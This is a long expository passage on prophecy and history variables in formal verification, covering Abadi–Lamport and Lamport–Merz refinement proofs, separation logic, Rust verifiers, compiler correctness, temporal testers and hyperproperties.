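Several processes use the queue at once. To add an element, a process reserves the next free slot of an array and then, in a separate step, stores the element there. To remove one, a process goes through the reserved slots in order and takes the first element it finds. Herlihy and Wing require the queue to be *linearizable*, which means each operation must appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end.

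Suppose one process reserves slot 1 for x and another reserves slot 2 for y. A third process, R, starts a removal, looks in slot 1 and finds nothing. The first two processes then store their elements and finish. Both additions are now complete, so the queue in the abstract specification must already hold x and y in a definite order. But the run can continue in two ways:

- R looks in slot 2 and takes y, and a later removal takes x. The order must have been y, x.
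- Before R moves again, two other processes remove elements, one after the other. The first gets x and the second gets y. The order must have been x, y.

Both continuations start from the same state after the same history, so no record of the past can tell us which order to assign.

Abadi and Lamport say that this queue was the first example they saw in which history variables were not enough, and that prophecy variables grew out of a suggestion by Jim Saxe. In a later note on their paper, Lamport wrote that Saxe's simpler example came first.

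### A history variable run backwards

Abadi and Lamport define a prophecy variable by reversing time in the definition of a history variable. The original specification is again S = (Σ, F, N, L), and the enlarged one is Sᵖ = (Σᵖ, Fᵖ, Nᵖ, Lᵖ), whose states are pairs (s, p).

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Σᵖ ⊆ Σ × P, for some set P | A new state is an old state together with a prediction from P |
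| P2 | Fᵖ = {(s, p) ∈ Σᵖ : s ∈ F} | A new state is initial exactly when its old part is |
| P3 | If ((s, p), (s′, p′)) ∈ Nᵖ, then (s, s′) ∈ N or s = s′ | A new step is an old step with predictions attached, or it changes nothing but p |
| P4 | If (s, s′) ∈ N and (s′, p′) ∈ Σᵖ, then ((s, p), (s′, p′)) ∈ Nᵖ for some p | Whatever the prediction after an old step, some prediction before it leads there |
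| P5 | Lᵖ = the traces that lie in L once p is dropped | The liveness condition ignores p |
| P6 | For every s ∈ Σ, the set of p with (s, p) ∈ Σᵖ is finite and not empty | Every old state has at least one prediction, and only finitely many |

P1, P3 and P5 are the same as H1, H3 and H5. H4 requires a matching value after a step, given the state before it. P4 reverses this and requires a matching value before the step, given the state after it. P6 has no counterpart among the conditions for history variables.

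The table gives the simple forms of P2 and P4. In the general forms, the enlarged machine may also take extra steps that change only p. With these steps, Abadi and Lamport's prophecy variables can slow a specification down as well as predict the future.

### A counter that stops somewhere below 10

Abadi and Lamport illustrate the definition with a machine that counts up from 0 and stops at some number below 10. Its state is (i, b), where i is the visible number and b is a hidden flag that is f (false) while the machine is counting and t (true) once it has stopped. The machine starts at (0, f). From (i, f) it can move to (i + 1, f), if i + 1 is below 10, or to (i, t), where it stays.

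The prophecy variable j predicts how many times the machine will still count. The enlarged states are (i, f, j) with i + j below 10, and (i, t, 0). Counting takes (i, f, j + 1) to (i + 1, f, j), and setting the flag takes (i, f, 0) to (i, t, 0). If j is 3 at the start, a full run is

(0, f, 3), (1, f, 2), (2, f, 1), (3, f, 0), (3, t, 0).

The original machine decides to stop when it has reached 3. The enlarged machine makes the same decision at the start. (Stuttering is always legal, so either machine can also halt early with the flag still false. Strictly speaking, j predicts the maximum number of counts.)

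The original step from (5, f) to (6, f) illustrates why P4 holds. We can choose any prediction for the later state. If we choose 2, the earlier prediction must be 3, and (5, f, 3) does lead to (6, f, 2).

But H4 fails. The original machine can count from (6, f) to (7, f), but the enlarged machine cannot count forward from (6, f, 0), because j would have to fall below 0. The enlarged machine can count from (5, f, 1) into this state, but its only step out is to set the flag.

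Each state (i, f) has 10 − i possible predictions and each state (i, t) has one, so P6 holds as long as i runs from 0 to 9. Abadi and Lamport make a small slip by letting i be any natural number, because the unreachable states with i ≥ 10 have no prediction and P6 requires at least one.

### Why each state may have only finitely many predictions

We need to show that S and Sᵖ permit the same visible traces. As with history variables, deleting p from a trace of Sᵖ gives a trace of S. The other direction is harder because, given a trace s₀, s₁, s₂, … of S, we have to find a prediction for every state in it.

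For history variables we could work forwards, because H4 guaranteed that no choice would block a later step. With prophecy variables a choice can block a later step, as (6, f, 0) shows, so we work backwards. We choose any prediction for sₙ, then P4 gives a suitable prediction for sₙ₋₁, and so on back to s₀. We cannot choose which prediction we reach at s₀, so P2 is stricter than H2 and requires every prediction to be a legal starting value.

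This argument covers a finite piece of the trace, but an infinite trace has no last state to work backwards from. We can start from s₅, s₆, or any later state, but each start may give a completely different list of predictions.

König's lemma solves the problem. A graph has an infinite path if it has finitely many starting points, each point has finitely many successors, and there are paths of every finite length from the starting points. Here we have infinitely many finite lists of predictions, but P6 allows only finitely many values for the first entry. So infinitely many lists share a first entry, p₀. Among those, infinitely many share a second entry, p₁, and so on. The shared entries p₀, p₁, p₂, … form one infinite list in which every step is legal.

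Without P6, the conclusion can be false. Suppose we remove the limit of 10, so that the original machine can count forever and j can be any natural number. P1 to P5 still hold. The original machine can now produce the trace 0, 1, 2, 3, … without end. The first *n* counts require a starting prediction of at least *n*, and no single number is large enough for every *n*. So the enlarged machine can produce every finite beginning of this trace but not the whole trace. Adding the variable has imposed a liveness requirement that was not in the original specification, namely that the counting eventually stops.

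### Naming the next action

This definition is elegant but hard to use. Lamport and Merz report that finding the right prophecy variable was difficult even in simple examples, and that they never managed it in a realistic one. Their replacement predicts steps instead of running a state machine backwards.

Suppose some of the legal steps of a specification fall into kinds Aᵢ, one for each i in a set P. The prophecy variable p names the kind that will come next. We add it by three rules:

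1. At the start, p is any element of P.
2. A step of kind Aᵢ can happen only if p = i. It then sets p to any element of P, which is the next prediction.
3. Every other step leaves p unchanged.

Adding p does not rule out any trace of the original specification, because for any trace we can set p at each point to the kind of the next Aᵢ step. If no such step follows, p can have any value.

For this reason, P does not need to be finite. In one example from Lamport and Merz's TLA+ manual, p predicts the next integer that a sender will send, which can be any integer. We can read the right predictions off the trace, so we don't need König's lemma. The unlimited counter is different because its variable predicts how many counts remain before the machine stops, and a trace that never stops has no such number.

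The manual also allows predictions that do not correspond exactly to kinds of step. The author then has to check that, whenever a predicted step occurs, at least one possible prediction would have allowed it. This is more work than for a history variable, but the TLA+ model checker, which explores all reachable states of a small instance, can help.

### An input that the system may discard

The averaging system from the first section, which receives integers one at a time and outputs the average so far, illustrates the rules. Lamport and Merz make *in* a hidden variable, so an observer sees only *out*. Specification C adds an *undo* step to this system. After an input arrives, *undo* can discard it by resetting *in* to *rdy*, without producing output or changing *num* and *sum*.

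An observer can't tell the two systems apart, because a discarded input leaves no visible trace. But no refinement mapping from C to the original system A exists. An input followed by an undo returns C to the state it was in before. A mapping would have to send these two steps to a legal run of A, but A cannot leave a state by an input step and return to it, because the only way to clear *in* is to produce an output, which increases *num*. The mapping also can't leave A's state unchanged for every input, because some inputs lead to outputs.

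The mapping needs to know whether the system will use or discard the current input. So we add a variable p with the values *do* and *undo*, which predicts whether the next output or undo step will be an output step or an undo step. An output step requires p = *do*, an undo step requires p = *undo*, and each then makes a new prediction. Input steps leave p alone. The mapping keeps *num* and *sum* as they are and changes only *in*:

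- If p = *undo*, the mapped *in* is *rdy*.
- Otherwise, the mapped *in* is *in*.

In the following run, the system uses the inputs 3 and −2 and discards the input 5.

| Step | *in* | *out* | *num* | *sum* | p | *in* (mapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | rdy | 0 | 0 | 0 | do | rdy |
| Input | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | do | 3 |
| Output | rdy | 3 | 1 | 3 | undo | rdy |
| Input | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | undo | rdy |
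| Undo | rdy | 3 | 1 | 3 | do | rdy |
| Input | −2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | do | −2 |
| Output | rdy | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | do | rdy |

In the mapped run, the input of 5 and the undo become stuttering steps, and what remains is a legal run of A.

Lamport and Merz point out that we could handle this example with a stuttering variable instead of a prophecy variable. The stuttering variable adds an extra step just before each output, when the system has already decided to use the input, and we map that step to A's input step. This works only because inputs are hidden and outputs are visible, which they admit is unrealistic.

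A system often needs several predictions at once. If the inputs wait in a queue, p can be a list with one prediction for each input. For example, if the queue holds 3, 2, 1, 4, 7 and the predictions are *do*, *undo*, *undo*, *do*, *undo*, the mapped queue holds 3, 4. If the items have no order, p can be a table with one entry for each item. At the order desk, the table would predict for each open order whether the customer will cancel it. Placing an order adds an entry, and paying or cancelling checks that the prediction was right and removes the entry. In the abstract specification, each customer decides when ordering whether to cancel, and the mapping can take that decision from the table.

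### Predictions that cannot come true

The three rules allow p to make a prediction that the system cannot fulfil. In an extreme example from Lamport and Merz, a variable *x* starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step. They add a prophecy variable whose value is either *go* or *stop*. The value *go* predicts an ordinary step, and *stop* predicts a step that satisfies the condition "false", which no step can satisfy.

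Once *p* is *stop*, the system can take no more steps, so *x* never changes again. But the original specification contains only a state machine, which always permits stuttering, so it already allowed *x* to stop at any number. The impossible prediction therefore adds no visible traces, and it removes none because every original trace also occurs with *p* always equal to *go*.

Now suppose the original specification also has a liveness condition that requires *x* to keep increasing. The enlarged specification keeps this condition, which excludes every run in which p becomes *stop*. In the remaining runs, p is always *go*, and the visible traces of these runs are exactly the original ones.

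The enlarged specification, however, is not *machine closed*. A specification is machine closed if its liveness condition adds no safety requirement, so that every finite run of the state machine can be extended to one that satisfies the condition. Here the state machine can set p to *stop*, after which no continuation satisfies the liveness condition. The liveness condition therefore forbids that step, although it seems to require only that something eventually happens. An engineer could not build a system from such a description, because the state machine no longer shows which steps are safe to take.

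Lamport and Merz say this does not matter because the enlarged specification serves only to verify the original one, and nobody has to implement it. They think readers who find the exclusion puzzling are treating the specification as a procedure that generates runs, when it is a condition that each complete run either meets or fails. This defence depends on being free to discard runs, which is harder in a system with probabilities.

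### A read whose moment depends on later writes

Lamport and Merz's realistic example is a simplified version of an algorithm that Yehuda Afek and colleagues published in 1993. A memory consists of several registers, each with its own writer. A reader needs a *snapshot*, meaning the values that all the registers held at a single instant, but can read only one register at a time.

Each register stores its value together with the number of times its writer has written to it. The reader reads all the registers in any order, then reads them all again. If the two passes agree, the reader returns the values. If they disagree, it makes two new passes. In this version, a reader may never finish if the writers keep writing. The full algorithm has an extra rule that guarantees that the reader finishes.

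The abstract specification requires the memory to be linearizable. Every operation has a visible beginning, a hidden step in which it takes effect, and a visible end. The hidden step of a write changes one register, and the hidden step of a read copies the whole memory at once. A refinement mapping must therefore determine at every moment whether a read in progress has taken effect.

Suppose there are two writers, W and U, whose registers both hold 0. The reader completes its first pass, then reads W's register for the second time and again finds 0. Then W writes 1 and finishes. The reader still has to read U's register for the second time.

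- If U does not write, the two passes agree and the reader returns (0, 0). Since this snapshot has the old value of W's register, the read must have taken effect before W's write.
- If U writes 5 before the reader gets to its register, the two passes disagree. The reader starts again and, if nobody writes any more, returns (1, 5). The read must have taken effect after U's write.

So when W finishes, the read has already taken effect in the first case but not in the second. The algorithm's state and history up to then are the same in both cases, so a refinement mapping would need information about whether U is going to write.

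### Postponing the choice

We could add a prophecy variable to the algorithm, but Lamport and Merz recommend changing the abstract specification instead. Their new specification has no hidden step for reads. For each reader, it keeps a list of all the values the whole memory has had since the read began. When a read begins, the reader's list contains only the current value of the memory. Each write adds the new value of the memory to the list of every reader in the middle of a read. When a read ends, it returns any element of the reader's list.

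| Event | The reader's list |
|---|---|
| The read begins | (0, 0) |
| W writes 1 | (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| U writes 5 (second case only) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 5) |

In the first case the reader returns the first element of the list, and in the second case it returns the third. The specification does not have to fix the returned value until the read ends, and by then the algorithm has determined it.

We can now check the algorithm against the new specification with a history variable that records the same list. We must show that the snapshot the reader returns is always in the list. The reader read each register once in each of the two passes that agreed, and found the same value and the same number of writes both times. So no register changed between its two readings, and between the two passes the memory held exactly the values that the reader returns. The whole argument is about the past, so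 we don't need a prophecy variable.

Lamport and Merz checked this part with the TLA+ model checker, which took about 10 hours on a laptop from around 2012. They limited the check to two readers, two writers, two possible register values and at most three writes by each writer, so the result is strong evidence but not a proof for larger cases.

We still have to show that the new specification implements the original one, and this does require a prophecy variable. When a read begins, the variable predicts the list position of the element the read will return. The read can end only by returning the element at that position. The prediction can be any positive integer, because any number of writes can happen during a read. If the prediction is 7 and the list never reaches seven elements, the read can never end, and the liveness condition excludes that run.

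The prediction determines when the read takes effect. If it is 1, the read takes effect immediately after it begins. If it is 3, the read takes effect immediately after the write that adds the third element. A stuttering variable supplies the steps that the mapping turns into the hidden steps of reads. A single write may need several of these steps, one for each reader whose predicted element it has just added.

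Prophecy is still needed, but in a short specification instead of an algorithm, which makes it much easier to handle. The proof that connects the two specifications does not involve Afek's algorithm, so it can be reused for other snapshot algorithms.

Lamport and Merz suggest the same approach for Herlihy and Wing's queue. The new specification replaces the queue with a partially ordered set, which records only the constraints on removal order that are already settled. In the example at the start of this section, x and y would both be in the set with no order between them. The proof that Herlihy and Wing's algorithm implements this specification needs no prophecy. A prophecy variable that predicts the order of removal then connects the new specification to the original one.

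### Prophecy in program logics

The prophecy variables described so far belong to state machines. Many proofs about programs instead use a Hoare-style program logic, in which assertions accompany the program's text. In *The Future is Ours*, Jung, Lepigre and colleagues (2020) added prophecy variables to Iris, a framework for *separation logic*. Separation logic is a kind of Hoare logic whose assertions also specify which parts of memory a thread owns.

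The person writing the proof adds two kinds of ghost instruction to the program. One creates a prophecy variable, and the other *resolves* it by fixing the value it was supposed to predict. When the program creates the variable, the person gets a predicted value but can assume nothing about it, so the proof has to cover every possible value. When the program resolves the variable, the person can assume that the prediction equals the actual value and drop the other cases.

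For example, suppose a program tosses a coin only when someone first looks at it, while the specification has a coin whose value is fixed from the start. We create a prophecy variable together with the program's coin, use its prediction as the value of the abstract coin, and resolve the variable when the program tosses the coin.

A proof that relied on a prediction would be unsound if two threads could resolve the same prophecy variable in different ways. Jung and colleagues prevent this by treating the right to resolve a prophecy variable as something a thread owns exclusively, just as it can own part of memory. This keeps the proof rules very simple.

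The program can never read the predicted value, which appears only in the proof, so the ghost instructions cannot influence what the program does. An erasure theorem shows that a program proved correct with these instructions is still correct after we delete them. Unlike Abadi and Lamport's prophecy variables, these therefore come close to being auxiliary in Owicki and Gries's stricter sense. Jung and colleagues used this method to verify several well-known concurrent algorithms, including Herlihy and Wing's queue.

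Some verifiers for the programming language Rust, including RustHorn and Creusot, use prophecy to reason about borrowed variables. In Rust, a function can borrow a variable, change it through a reference and then give it back. Nothing else can use the variable during the loan. RustHorn and Creusot represent such a reference as a pair of the current value and a prediction of the value at the end of the loan.

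Suppose *x* is 5 and the program lends it out. The verifier represents the reference as the pair (5, *v*), where *v* is unknown, and immediately records that *x* will be *v* when the loan ends. If the borrower adds 1, the pair becomes (6, *v*). When the loan ends, the verifier adds the fact that the two parts are equal, so *v* and *x* are both 6. The verifier doesn't need to model the memory or track which reference points where. The prediction exists only in the logical formulas, so there is nothing to remove from the compiled program.

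### Prophecy in a compiler

Compilers also need facts about the future. A variable is *live* at a point in a program if the program may still read its present value. If it is not live, the compiler can remove the assignment that produced the value. Compilers usually find live variables by working backwards through the program text, which makes correctness proofs awkward because the proofs usually follow the execution forwards. Rinard and Gadient proposed treating the result of such an analysis as a prophecy variable. The execution carries a prediction and gets stuck if the prediction is wrong.

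Rinard (2026), in *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler*, implements this in a compiler. An analysis has *predict* clauses, which limit how the prediction can change from one step to the next, and *check* clauses, which the prediction must satisfy. From these, the compiler generates code that computes the predictions, along with proofs of four properties. *Progress* means that every step of the original program is still possible with the predictions attached, and *preservation* means that the predictions add no new steps. These two properties correspond to the two inclusions in the test for auxiliary variables. *Validity* means that the computed predictions satisfy the clauses, and *extremality* means that they are the largest or smallest sets that do so, depending on the analysis.

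One of Rinard's examples concerns an assignment x := a + b that comes before a branch. One side of the branch later reads x, but the other never does. The compiler moves the assignment past the branch, so that the program computes a + b only where it needs the result. The proof compares the original program with the transformed one, step by step, and uses two added variables. A prophecy variable predicts the set of live variables, and a history variable records the assignments that the compiler has removed from their old places but not yet put back. The refinement mapping then has three cases for each variable x:

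- If x is live and no assignment to it is waiting, x has the same value in both programs.
- If x is live and the assignment x := a + b is waiting, the value of x in the original program equals the present value of a + b in the transformed one.
- If x is not live, its values in the two programs need not be related.

Without the prophecy variable, the mapping would have to require the original and transformed programs to agree on x even on the side of the branch that never reads x, where the transformed program has no correct value for it.

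The correctness theorem guarantees that if the original program halts, the transformed program halts with the same observable values. A companion theorem covers programs that run forever. Neither theorem implies that the transformation preserves errors. If the assignment contains a division by zero and the compiler moves the assignment past the branch, some runs that used to fail will now succeed.

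Rinard also proves that the transformation is optimal, in the sense that no other valid solution of the same constraints makes the program execute a given assignment fewer times. A second transformation, which avoids computing the same expression repeatedly, uses four prophecy variables and two history variables. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proofs for both transformations, and Rinard knows of no earlier machine-checked proofs of their correctness and optimality. Claude Code, a coding agent using the model Opus 4.8, wrote the entire system under Rinard's supervision.

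Unlike the other predictions in this section, these can't depend on which branch a particular run will take, because the compiler has to compute them before the program runs. Before the branch, the compiler predicts that x is live because some continuation reads it, even if a particular run takes a branch that doesn't. The other predictions, such as that an input will be undone or that a read will return the third element of its list, each concern a single run, and whether they are right depends only on that run.

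## What auxiliary variables let a trace property say

So far, auxiliary variables have mostly helped to prove that one specification implements another, but they can also help to state requirements. They make some requirements easier to state, and they let a logic express others that it otherwise could not. Some requirements cannot be stated as trace properties whatever variables we add, because whether a run meets them depends on other runs too.

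### A label for every part of a formula

The past-time logic described earlier has a counterpart for the future. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) adds two operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- "Next *f*" is true if *f* is true at the following step.
- "*f* until *g*" is true if *g* is true at some step, now or later, and *f* is true at every step from now until then.

"Eventually *g*" is short for "true until *g*", and "always *f*" means that *f* is true now and at every later step. A trace meets a formula if the formula is true at its first step.

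The truth of "*f* until *g*" can depend on the whole rest of the trace, but an identity like the one for "since" reduces it to two neighbouring steps:

*f* until *g* = *g* or (*f* and next (*f* until *g*)).

Kesten and Pnueli, in *A Compositional Approach to CTL\* Verification*, replace the temporal parts of a formula with new true-or-false variables. Pnueli and Zaks, in *On the Merits of Temporal Testers*, explain how to build the *temporal testers* used for this. A tester is a small state machine that runs alongside the system and outputs, at every step, whether a given formula is true there. If *x* is the output and *x*′ is its value at the next step, the tester for "*f* until *g*" requires *x* = (*g* or (*f* and *x*′)) at every step. The tester for "next *f*" requires *x* to equal the value of *f* at the next step.

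Suppose Ana orders a lamp and pays for it, then orders a desk and cancels it, and does nothing more after step 6.

| Step | Event | Once Ana cancelled | Eventually Ana cancels | (Ana does not pay) until Ana cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana orders a lamp | false | true | false |
| 2 | Ana pays for the lamp | false | true | false |
| 3 | Ana orders a desk | false | true | true |
| 4 | Ben orders a chair | false | true | true |
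| 5 | Ana cancels the desk | true | true | true |
| 6 | Ben pays for the chair | true | false | false |

We can fill in the column about the past from the top, using each event and the value above it. We fill in the two columns about the future from the bottom. At step 6 both values are false because Ana never cancels again, and at step 5 both are true because she cancels there. Each earlier value follows from the event at that step and the value below.

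The last column gives the order desk's label about the future. If Ana has at most one open order at a time, "this order will be cancelled" means "Ana orders, and (Ana does not pay) until Ana cancels", which is false at step 1 and true at step 3. "Eventually Ana cancels" would be wrongly true at step 1, because the order she later cancels is the one for the desk, placed at step 3.

We can also fill in the columns about the future from the top, by guessing each value and checking it later. Suppose we guess at step 1 that "eventually Ana cancels" is false. The step condition then keeps the label false until step 5, where the cancellation requires it to be true, so the guess fails. A wrong guess of "true" is harder to catch, because if Ana never cancelled, the label could stay true forever and every pair of neighbouring steps would still satisfy the condition.

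The tester therefore also needs a *fairness condition*, which requires that *x* be false or *g* be true at infinitely many steps. Together, the two conditions allow only the correct labels. Wherever *g* is true or *f* is false, the present step alone determines *x*, and the earlier values of *x* follow from it. If such steps eventually stop occurring, *x* stays constant from then on, and the fairness condition makes it false. For a trace that ends, Pnueli and Zaks instead require *x* to equal *g* at the last step.

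A tester must be *sound*, meaning its output is always correct, and *complete*, meaning it can label every possible trace. Without completeness, a tester with no runs would count as sound, as Zaks (2007) points out in *Formal Verification Using Static and Dynamic Analyses*. Completeness also ensures that the tester excludes none of the system's traces, so *x* is an auxiliary variable by the test of hiding. The variable *x* resembles Abadi and Lamport's prophecy variables, since each value after a step has a matching value before it. But their condition P5 requires the liveness condition to ignore the new variable, and *x* violates this because the fairness condition mentions it.

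With these labels, a requirement about the whole trace becomes a check on single steps. For example, if *x* is the label for "eventually Ana pays or cancels", the requirement "whenever Ana orders, she eventually pays or cancels" becomes the invariant "if Ana orders, *x* is true".

For nested formulas, we replace the innermost temporal part with its label and repeat. Pnueli and Zaks work through a formula with five temporal operators that needs only four testers, because one part occurs twice. An automaton that only accepts or rejects a whole trace is harder to combine in this way, because it determines whether a formula is true at the start but not at later steps. To evaluate "*f* until *g*", we need to know at which steps *f* and *g* are true. The combined tester's description grows in proportion to the length of the formula, but its number of states can grow exponentially.

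These labels add convenience but no expressive power, because each one stands for an LTL formula that can always replace it.

### Requirements that need a hidden variable

LTL cannot express the requirement that *p* is true at every even step, counting the first step as 0. Wolper (1983) proved this in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, and noted that requiring *p* to be true at step 0 and then to alternate is too strong, because it excludes the trace in which *p* is always true. Requiring *p* at step 0 and two steps after every step at which it is true is also too strong, because it excludes a trace in which *p* is true at every even step and at step 1, but not at step 3.

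Wolper's proof uses traces Tᵢ in which *p* is false only at step *i*. Tᵢ meets the requirement when *i* is odd and violates it when *i* is even. Wolper shows that a formula with *n* "next" operators has the same truth value on every Tᵢ with *i* > *n*, so it cannot distinguish Tₙ₊₁ from Tₙ₊₂, although only one of them meets the requirement.

The proof is by induction on how the formula is built:

- The label *p* is true at step 0 of all these traces.
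- "And", "or" and "not" give equal results when their parts have equal values.
- "Next *f*" has the value on Tᵢ that *f* has on Tᵢ₋₁, because removing the first step of Tᵢ gives Tᵢ₋₁. Since *f* has one fewer "next", its value is the same for every *i* greater than *n*.
- The value of "*f* until *g*" on Tᵢ depends on *f* and *g* there and on "*f* until *g*" on Tᵢ₋₁. We can apply the identity repeatedly until we reach Tₙ. As *f* and *g* have constant values on all the traces after Tₙ, the result does not depend on *i*.

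A hidden variable *q* solves the problem. The formula requires that there is some sequence of values for *q* such that *q* is true at step 0, *q* changes at every step, and *p* is true whenever *q* is:

∃*q* : *q* and always (if *q*, next not *q*) and always (if not *q*, next *q*) and always (if *q*, *p*).

The flipping bit from the discussion of history variables is the only sequence of values that alternates in this way. A designer who adds that bit to the state can write the requirement as "always (if *q*, *p*)". Every step counts toward this requirement, so inserting a stuttering step could change whether a trace meets it. Lamport and Merz's specifications must not be sensitive to stuttering, so they could count only the steps that change a variable.

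LTL with hidden variables can express exactly the *ω-regular* properties, which are the sets of infinite traces that a *Büchi automaton* can recognise. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states and may have several possible moves at each step. It accepts a trace if some sequence of moves visits an accepting state infinitely often.

*Automata, Games and Verification* (Finkbeiner, 2011) shows how to turn any Büchi automaton into a formula with one hidden variable for each automaton state, which is true when the automaton is in that state. The formula requires the automaton to begin in an initial state, be in only one state at a time, make only moves that match the labels on the trace, and visit an accepting state infinitely often.

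For example, an automaton for "eventually *p* is true forever" can wait in one state and then move, at any step, to an accepting state that it can stay in only while *p* is true. The hidden variable for the accepting state then works as a prediction that *p* will be true from now on.

In the other direction, Finkbeiner translates each formula into a logic that quantifies over sets of steps, and from there into an automaton. To hide a variable, the translation removes it from the automaton's input, and the automaton guesses its value instead. We don't need the full language, since *On the Expressive Power of QLTL* (2007) cites the result that "next", "eventually" and existential quantifiers suffice.

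This power makes it much harder to decide whether a formula can be true. Wolper notes that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time needed to do so for the quantified logic. Wolper's alternative extends LTL with operators defined by grammars. These operators can express the even-step requirement, and deciding whether a formula can be true still takes only polynomial space, as it does for LTL.

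Kesten and Pnueli mention in *Complete Proof System for QPTL* that quantified variables can also be used to state that one system refines another. Quantification hides these variables in the same way that specifications hide their internal state.

A requirement with hidden variables is still a trace property. A trace meets "there is a *q* such that *F*" if some values of *q* make *F* true together with that trace. This doesn't depend on the system or its other traces.

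The same is true of any label whose values are a function of the trace, even if no automaton could compute it. Such labels let us express every trace property trivially. Given a set of traces, we attach a bit that is true if the trace is in the set and false otherwise, and require the bit to be true at the first step. But we can't go beyond trace properties, because the trace determines the labels, so any condition on both is a condition on the trace alone.

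### What the agent could have done

Suppose a customer orders a made-to-measure desk, the agent accepts, the shop builds the desk, and the customer cancels. The shop loses the cost of the desk. We want a label for the moment of acceptance that is true if the agent could have avoided the loss. That is, the label should be true if the same shop has a possible run that is identical up to the agent's decision, but in which the agent decides differently and no loss follows.

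In shop A, the agent can accept or decline any order, so the label should be true. In shop B, the software has no option to decline, so the label should be false. But the trace is the same in both shops, so any function of the trace gives the same value for both and must be wrong for one of them.

This argument applies to both history variables and prophecy variables. Even a perfect prediction of the entire run would not help, because the run continues the same way in both shops.

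To set the label correctly, we need to know where each available action would have led. Recording only which actions are available would give the two shops different traces, and a label could use that difference, but this is not enough in general. Suppose that in shop C the agent can decline an order, but a manager overrules every refusal. Declining is available in both A and C, but it prevents the loss only in A.

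With a model of the system, we can work out for each state whether the agent can still avoid a loss, and attach the answer to the state as a label. A requirement on the labelled traces is then a trace property. The labels are correct only for the system that the model describes, so a mistake in the model can make them wrong.

*Branching-time* logics evaluate formulas on a system instead of on a single trace, and they have operators for "on some possible continuation" and "on every possible continuation". Graf (1984) showed that a linear-time logic and a branching-time logic can each express a property that the other cannot. Graf also proved that no linear-time logic is more expressive than the branching-time one, so strengthening the linear logic cannot make it express everything the branching-time logic can. Kesten and Pnueli's method for CTL\*, which combines both kinds of logic, replaces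 the temporal operators with new variables. The remaining claims, about "some run" or "every run", have to be checked on the system.

Adding a prophecy variable can change what is possible from a given state. When Abadi and Lamport's counter is at 6, "the counter could still reach 7" is true in the original machine but false in the enlarged one if the prediction is 0, although the two machines have the same visible traces. We therefore have to use the original system, without predictions, to evaluate claims about what could have happened.

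### Leaks and averages

A requirement on the whole set of a system's traces is called a *hyperproperty*. Clarkson and Schneider define it in *Hyperproperties* (2009) as the set of acceptable sets of traces. A trace property P corresponds to the hyperproperty that accepts every set of traces contained in P. Most hyperproperties don't have this form, and we can often show that a particular one doesn't with the same argument as for the shops.

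One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a system that holds a secret bit and outputs 0, 1 or the secret, choosing arbitrarily. Its possible traces, written as (secret, output), are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. Another system always outputs the secret, so its only traces are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and anyone who sees the output learns the secret. The trace (0, 0) occurs in both systems, so we can't tell from any label computed from it whether the secret has leaked.

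The leaking system also implements the secure one, because its traces are a subset of the secure system's traces. So implementation, which preserves every trace property, does not in general preserve hyperproperties.

One common way to rule out leaks is *generalized noninterference*. It requires that for any two traces, the system has a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. The leaking system violates this because combining the secret from (0, 0) with the output from (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which is not one of its traces.

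Some hyperproperties are not trace properties even though they continue to hold when traces are removed from a system. *Observational determinism* requires any two traces with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. A system without inputs meets this requirement if it always outputs 0, or if it always outputs 1, but a system that can do either does not. If the requirement were a trace property, the third system would meet it too, because each of its traces is a trace of one of the first two.

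Averages over runs have the same problem. Clarkson and Schneider note that requiring a service's average response time to be below one second is a trace property if the average is taken within each run, but not if it is taken over all runs.

Suppose a run contains a single request, which takes 2 seconds. If the other possible runs have single requests that take 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, the average over the four runs is 0.75 seconds, and the system meets the second requirement. If the slow run is the only possible one, the average is 2 seconds and the system fails. No label on the slow run can determine whether the system meets the requirement. Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, also count bounds on the probabilities of events among the requirements that cannot be decided from single traces.

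The expected total reward in a Markov decision process is an average over runs. The total reward of one run is a function of its trace, so extra variables can help define it. The expected total also depends on the other runs and their probabilities, which come from the process and the policy.

We can state and check many hyperproperties if we change the system instead of the labels. One method, *self-composition*, runs two copies of the system side by side, so each trace of the combined system contains a pair of original traces. Observational determinism then becomes the ordinary trace property that if the two copies receive the same public inputs, their public outputs always agree. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, Lamport and Schneider (2021) extend this method to a larger class of hyperproperties, including all the security conditions they had seen expressed in this way.

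Alternatively, we can use a logic that refers to several traces, such as HyperLTL, which *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys. HyperLTL adds the quantifiers "for every trace" and "there is a trace" to LTL. They resemble the quantifier that hides a variable, but a hidden variable can take any sequence of values, while HyperLTL's quantifiers range only over traces that the system can produce. The truth of a HyperLTL formula therefore depends on the system.

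Hidden variables can stand for another run of the system, but only if we write the system's description into the formula. For shop A, the formula would require that there is a run obeying shop A's rules that matches the actual run up to the agent's decision and avoids the loss. Shop B would need a different formula, with shop B's rules.

Requirements of the form "for every trace there is another trace" are much harder to check than those that use only "for every trace". The proof has to construct the second trace, and the right choice at one step may depend on what the first trace does later. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) uses prophecies to supply that information.

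## The completeness theorems

In each example so far, somebody had to think of a variable that made the proof work. A *completeness theorem* shows that, for a large class of specifications, suitable variables exist whenever one specification implements another. Abadi and Lamport proved such a theorem in the paper that introduced prophecy variables. Suppose that S1 implements S2, and that:

- S1 is machine closed;
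- S2 has *finite invisible nondeterminism*;
- S2 is *internally continuous*.

Then we can add a history variable to S1, followed by a prophecy variable, so that a refinement mapping exists from the enlarged specification to S2. The two variables satisfy conditions H1 to H5 and P1 to P6, so the enlarged specification has the same visible traces as S1. The prophecy variable may need the general forms of P2 and P4.

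Bengt Jonsson and Eugene Stark had already proved similar results for smaller classes of specifications. The three hypotheses are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the mapping that leaves every state unchanged proves that a specification implements itself, even if the specification violates them.

### What the hypotheses rule out

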